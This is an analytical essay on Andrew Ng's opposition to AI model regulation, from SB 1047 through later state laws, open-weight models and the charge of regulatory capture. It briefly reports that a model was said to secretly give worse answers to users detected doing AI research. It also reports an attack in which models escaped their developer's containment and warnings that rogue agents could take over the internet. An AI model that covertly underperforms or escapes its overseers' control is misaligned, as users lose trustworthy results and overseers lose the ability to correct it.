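The objection about open models held up best. The bill barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a lightly fine-tuned copy, would cause critical harm. The original developer remained responsible until someone else fine-tuned the model using nearly a third of the computing needed to train a model at the bill's threshold. The committee doubted that fine-tuning could reach that scale. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces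 of text), while OpenAI said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or one 65-millionth as many. So the bill might well have kept a sufficiently dangerous model from becoming open-weight. Ng saw this as an attack on open source, but a supporter of the bill would have seen it as its purpose.

### A start-up with $1 million

Suppose a start-up spends $1 million on computing to fine-tune an open-weight model that cost $150 million to train and is large enough to be covered. At the bill's ratio of $100 million for 10^26 operations, $1 million buys about 10^24 operations. The fine-tuning threshold is 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, so the start-up is not a "developer" under the final bill. It needs no protocol, auditor or signed statement, though ordinary laws still apply to its product.

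In June it would also have been exempt, but the exemption would have been less secure. The fine-tuning threshold then had no dollar amount, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the number of operations below 10^24. Ng warned that the division could do this "arbitrarily", which was an exaggeration, since it had to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards.

The start-up could still lose out if the original developer decided not to release its model. Ng also had a point when he called the bill hard to follow. The final definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" can be read as covering only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which is probably the reverse of what the drafters meant.

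### The fight over the bill

Ng urged his readers to speak out and took his case to Wiener and the press. "There are sensible proposals for AI regulations", he told Fortune, but he said SB 1047 was not one of them. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Wiener "didn't say much" when they spoke, and that in July, a month before the largest changes to the bill, Ng felt the changes so far had not met his concerns. When Ng said he would love to see a law against nonconsensual deepfake pornography, Wiener answered that other bills dealt with it and that "you can't do everything in one bill".

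LeCun, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "more hurtful than helpful", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024).

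OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill and said they wanted a single federal standard, according to ConnectSafely's *AI Policy Update*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought this was a poor excuse. He replied in *In Support of SB 1047* that everyone would prefer a federal law but that Congress had almost no chance of passing one soon.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the bill came too early. The company then proposed amendments, and Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable" ones. Amodei later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

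The bill's best-known scientific supporters had already disagreed with Ng about extinction. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Bengio replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August with a longer case for the bill, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), which carried a note that Wiener's office had helped to arrange it.

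Bengio argued that the bill regulated lightly because developers would assess their own risks, and because it mostly turned promises they had already made to governments into law. But he also wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", which is roughly what self-assessment is, although the bill also required outside audits. He was more persuasive about open models. He described one that people were using on a huge scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the developer could not withdraw the model. Ng would presumably answer that the law should punish the people making the images. It should, but punishment would come too late if someone used a model to build a weapon that killed thousands of people.

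### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

One of Newsom's reasons for the veto was close to Ng's principle. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether people were using it in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He also asked for more empirical evidence, as Ng had.

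Newsom's other main reason was that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. This went against Ng's position, because a law written to fix that problem would cover more developers, including the small ones Ng wanted to protect. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. He did not mention open source, perjury or liability for misuse, which were among Ng's chief complaints.

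There is no direct evidence that Ng influenced the decision. Newsom did not mention Ng in the veto message, and he named Li as the expert adviser on future safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Many people helped turn engineers against the bill, and Ng may have been one of them.

Ng was still delighted, and began his next letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!" He thanked LeCun, Li, the investor Martin Casado and several others, and said that Li and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians". He quoted Newsom's call for evidence but left out the passages in which the governor agreed with Wiener. Ng said that he instead wanted more money for researchers studying AI risks and more transparency about AI models. He had earlier called for a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and for standard watermarks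 on AI-generated content. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) reported that Newsom had just signed bills on both subjects, among 17 on generative AI in 30 days.

Wiener criticized the veto in a California State Senate press release, saying it left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

### From a moratorium to the executive order

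Ng next turned to stopping such bills in every state at once. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Tene, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, 2025). Eight days later, in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), Ng said he was disappointed and argued that a delay would have given regulators time to learn, since lobbyists get bad laws passed most easily while a technology is new and few people understand it. As an example of such learning, he cited Texas, where legislators had narrowed a broad bill to specific applications.

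The ban was an odd one for Ng to support because it would have blocked many of the application-based rules he recommends. It would have applied to state laws on AI systems and automated decisions as well as models, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) explained. Ng conceded that ten years was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested a two-year ban limited to the worst proposals.

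In March 2026 Ng endorsed a narrower plan, a White House proposal for federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that states would keep their general consumer protections and control over their own use of AI, but could not limit its development. He feared that one badly written state law could hold back AI everywhere. The plan fits his principle much better than the 2025 ban did. But it has the weakness Aaronson pointed out in 2024, since overriding state rules on models protects nobody unless Congress replaces them with something adequate.

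Ng's position shifted a little in June 2026, after the White House issued an executive order on frontier models. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he called the order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise". It called for stronger cyberdefenses and set up a voluntary process for companies to share their models with the government. Anthropic's Mythos had become much better at finding security flaws in software, and Ng accepted that attackers might exploit those flaws before defenders could fix them, writing that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk".

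The risk came from what a model could do, before anyone had put it into a product. That is hard to reconcile with Ng's 2024 claim that safety is not a property of models. He can still say he opposes *compulsory* duties on developers, since companies share their models voluntarily under the order.

He also warned against overreacting, and compared AI with commercial hair braiding. Many states require hundreds of hours of training for a braiding license, and he thought having no regulation would be better. He is probably right about braiding, where even the worst likely outcome, lice, is minor. The comparison doesn't help much with AI, because people disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be.

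### The state laws that passed

Exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, Wiener's SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, release reports about their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" because it relies on transparency.

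New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, brings back the outside audits that Newsom had vetoed. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

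In his July 2025 letter, before the RAISE Act became law, Ng called it "ambiguous and unreasonable" and a threat to open source. He doesn't seem to have written a letter about SB 53 or SB 315. SB 53 mainly requires the transparency he had asked for after the veto, but it places that requirement on the developers of models, and the preemption he supports could override the law.

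## Open models and the charge that warnings serve large companies

Ng opposes rules on AI models partly because he wants people to be able to download and change the models. He returned to the subject in June 2026, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. In the previous two weeks, Anthropic and then the US government had restricted access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model at the time.

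### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits on uses such as hacking and bioweapons, which Ng thought "well justified on safety grounds". He objected to the limit on using the model to build competing language models. He wrote that Anthropic at first enforced this limit secretly, by giving worse answers to people it detected doing language-model research. After a backlash, the company began telling users, but it still withheld the model's newest abilities from AI researchers.

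The secrecy is hard to defend because a researcher who gets a bad result needs to know whether the idea failed or Anthropic weakened the tool.

The limit itself is more debatable. Ng says Anthropic argued that it was unsafe for other people to be able to make advances in AI, which he thought "rang hollow". A serious worry of this kind is that AI systems doing AI research could advance the technology faster than people can make it safe. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that in July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. But Willison also notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its own code with its programming tool, Claude Code. If the danger is AI speeding up AI research, Anthropic has to explain why its own staff should carry on.

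The government went further on 12 June, when it barred foreign nationals without a license from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with weaker safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The dates come from Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which also reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it.

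Ng wrote his letter before the government backed down. He didn't think the export controls were appropriate, and he predicted that other countries would now put more money into alternatives such as open source. He cited China's chip industry as a precedent, since it progressed slowly for decades until the United States limited its access to foreign chips.

An open-weight model suits customers who worry about losing access, because once a hospital or ministry has copied the weights onto its own computers, no supplier can switch the model off. Customers still have reason to want this now that Fable 5 is back, since anyone who lost the service for 18 days will plan for it to happen again.

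Switching to open-weight models is only a partial remedy, though. China currently dominates them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), so a country that switched could keep the model it had but would often depend on a Chinese company to publish the next one. It would still need chips. Ng acknowledged that training frontier models is hard and that these countries might not succeed.

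### Research, competition and scrutiny

Ng also argued that everyone in AI, including Anthropic, has benefited from open research. His example was the paper in which researchers at Google Brain, his former team, described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He is right that the paper was important, but its readers still needed money, data and chips to build a model, whereas people who download weights get a finished one. Someone could consistently want companies to publish their research and keep their most dangerous weights private.

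Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, strengthened the argument from competition in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that it performed nearly as well as the best American models. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an "awful" precedent.

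Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Replit and many other companies, argues against restrictions on open models. It says that open models would let start-ups and universities build on an advanced model without paying frontier prices for every task, let outsiders find the models' weaknesses, and give people defending computer systems tools as good as the attackers'. It also says that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. The attack on Hugging Face that same month supports this last point, because OpenAI had sole control of the models involved and still failed to contain them.

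Ng did not sign the letter. All the signers were organizations, more than 270 of them by 3 August. They included Amazon, where Ng is a director, but not DeepLearning.AI, AI Fund, Landing AI or Coursera. His absence probably means little, given how closely the letter matches his views.

### When nobody can undo a release

The signers admitted that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei made the same point at greater length three days later, in a post on Anthropic's website. If criminals misuse a closed model, its developer can block their accounts, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. They can also remove its safeguards, as Ng himself pointed out in 2024 when he argued that developers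 shouldn't be liable for the results.

The main attraction of open weights is also the main danger, because nobody can take the model away from whoever has it, whether that is a hospital or a terrorist.

How much this matters depends on whether a given model helps attackers more than defenders. In cybersecurity the signers have a reasonable case, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where he feared a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He seems right that biology is different, since a company can release a software patch in a day but vaccinating a country takes much longer. This doesn't settle whether any current model would help an attacker enough to matter, which Amodei wanted developers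 to find out by testing models before release.

Ng's praise for some of Fable 5's safeguards makes his position harder to defend. If a model is capable enough to need limits on hacking and bioweapons, an open-weight model of the same ability needs them too, but its users can remove them. Ng could reply that no open-weight model is that capable yet, but Kimi K3 was already close to the frontier, so that may not be true for long.

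Amodei said that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, he wrote, because the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted three other things:

- The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
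- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests. Less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The third proposal formally treats open and closed models alike, but the tests would probably be harder for a strong open model to pass, because the developer of a closed one can point to its safeguards and its monitoring of users. That may be the right result if the danger is real. It would also benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models. Less distillation by cheaper rivals would benefit Anthropic too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warned that restricting access might favor large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated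 attackers.

### How the capture charge works

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by established companies so that the rules favor them over competitors. Ng's version goes like this:

1. A leading AI company says that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Lawmakers respond with licenses, audits or liability for anyone who develops a model.
3. The company can afford to comply, but start-ups and open-source projects can't, so it ends up with fewer competitors.

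Ng made the charge in an October 2023 interview with The Australian Financial Review, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called the idea of licensing AI "massively, colossally dumb", though he favored "thoughtful regulation".

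Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the "big-tech conspiracy" he said Ng was describing. This was a good answer to the claim that all the warnings came from companies protecting their profits. But Ng had accused only some companies, and they could exploit the fear even if a few scientists were sincere. Elon Musk's reply is more relevant to the third step. He said that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars and "not some startup in a garage", which suggests that lawmakers could regulate the supercomputers without regulating startups.

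Ng extended the charge from companies to individuals in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his letter in The Batch's Halloween issue of 30 October 2024, a month after the veto of SB 1047. He listed other rewards for spreading fear. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, because a technology that could destroy the world seems valuable. Researchers get attention, politicians can present themselves as saviors, and some people can sell services that help companies comply with new rules. He had also seen people begin with mild warnings, enjoy the praise and become more alarmist, and he thought the wish to stay consistent then kept some of them going.

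All of this is plausible, but much of it applies to skeptics too. A famous scientist who dismisses AI extinction as science fiction also gets attention, and Ng has publicly argued against such fears since 2015.

### Does the charge fit what companies did?

The third step depends on who has to comply. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. But New York's RAISE Act, for example, imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same cost would be less than 1%. A threshold like that removes most of the advantage large companies would gain over start-ups, though it doesn't help a large company that wants to release a very capable open model.

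The companies' behavior doesn't fit the charge well either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is odd if they were spreading fear to get such laws passed, though they may have wanted a federal law they liked better. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI signed the open letter defending open weights, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused.

However, OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it acted on principle. The company was missing from the first list of signers. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position, and reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saw a risk of regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

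Anthropic fits the charge best, since it warns loudly, sells closed models and wants mandatory tests. But the warnings may have hurt it. Ng quoted Sam Altman's joke that Anthropic was claiming to have built a bomb and offering to sell people a bomb shelter for $100 million. Ng added that marketing like this makes the government more likely to believe the company and restrict the "bomb". If he was right about why the export controls came, Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days because of its own attempt at marketing.

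In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, attracted a huge audience with a warning that AI could threaten humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. It is hard to see this as advertising, because a company that wanted to look like the safe choice would be unlikely to have a senior researcher say it had no plan.

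Amodei then called for a slowdown that would include Anthropic. He warned that many rogue agents might take over the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Altman, who had joked about the bomb shelter, backed the call, as did Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

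Slowing down would set Anthropic back, which makes the warning more credible than if only its rivals were burdened. But a slowdown could also benefit the leading companies by keeping others from overtaking them. Axios reported that Sacks dismissed the legislation Amodei proposed in November as "regulatory capture". Ng had made a similar charge on Bloomberg TV in September about the industry's warnings.

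### What a motive can tell you

If a locksmith tells every customer that their lock is weak, whatever its condition, his warning is worthless as evidence. The lock may still be weak, so it makes sense to have someone else test it.

The same goes for AI companies. If Anthropic would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, people should give its warning little weight, but they shouldn't conclude that AI is safe. They would need evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, such as outside tests of its models or what Hugging Face found on its own systems.

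Ng came close to saying this himself near the end of *The Psychology of AI Doom*, where he wrote that a particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight. This is the best advice in the letter, though it follows a long list of other people's possible motives.

The test applies to Ng as well. The start-ups he invests in could benefit from free models and light regulation, so people would expect him to defend both even if the risk were substantial. His attack on Anthropic is a little more credible because he sits on the board of Amazon, one of its investors. Hinton does better than most on this test because he gave up his job at Google. The test doesn't show which of them is right about extinction.

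### The "anti-AI coalition"

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), Ng turned from companies to campaigners. He said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, but he was worried about organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His evidence was a large study by a UK group, which he had found through the AI Panic blog and did not name.

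The study was most likely a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organization that researches social movements. The trial dates from the same month as Ng's letter and has similar results. AI Panic, written by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, had covered a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, according to *AI PANIC* in the newsletter directory Reletter.

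*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with 3,467 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores seem to rank the harms against one another, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

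Ng was right about the purpose of such research. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". It asked for $52,750 and planned to test messages about jobs, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. But it stated its purpose openly, and it started from polls showing that most people were already concerned about AI. It wanted to learn how to turn that concern into action, which is a normal aim for campaigners.

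*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) would have been a better target for Ng. It tested 18 messages on six themes by showing them to 1,063 Americans four at a time and asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Ng probably cited a different study, because these respondents were American and none of the themes was the environment, though he also mentioned jobs and children as messages that move people.

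The researchers wanted to create public demand for policies that reduce AI risks, among which they included extinction. They explained that a vivid story, such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They recommended exploiting this bias, which Ng had warned the Senate about. The harms they described were real, but Ng had good reason to object to the method.

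He was less convincing when he put these campaigners in one "coalition" with AI companies seeking regulatory capture. People who campaign against data centers are not natural allies of companies that can't operate without them. He also compared fear of AI with fear of nuclear power, saying that oil companies had encouraged the latter and that it had led to millions of deaths from air pollution. The example shows that exaggerated fear can kill people, but not that fear of AI is exaggerated.

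### Was the extinction argument beaten back?

Ng wrote in the same letter that "doomsayers" had been pushing the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and "fortunately our community beat it back". The two studies offer only limited support for this because they measured which messages people found compelling or would act on. Someone can believe a warning without acting on it, especially if the danger seems remote or unpleasant to think about.

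Survey results differ on whether public worry about loss of control is falling. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that around 60% of people were worried and that the figure was holding steady, while the Effective Altruism Forum post cited a survey in which it had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. In experiments that University of Zurich researchers published in 2025, texts about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats, but participants remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses.

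Campaigners were also still warning that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on spreading that message.

That summer, the Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a concrete example to use. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August, and its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservative and liberal men and women all responded well to a case for safety rules that began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turned to the attack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show what the country thinks, but these suggest that people will listen to talk of catastrophe if it comes last.

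By mid-September, warnings of extinction were back in the news, some of them from people who ran the leading AI companies. The public did not necessarily share their fear. In an earlier survey by King's College London, 41% of the British public said they were afraid of AI, and 57% expected it to cause widespread unemployment, a more ordinary worry. In March, Ng could fairly say that the extinction argument moved few people to act, but six months later he was on television arguing against it again.
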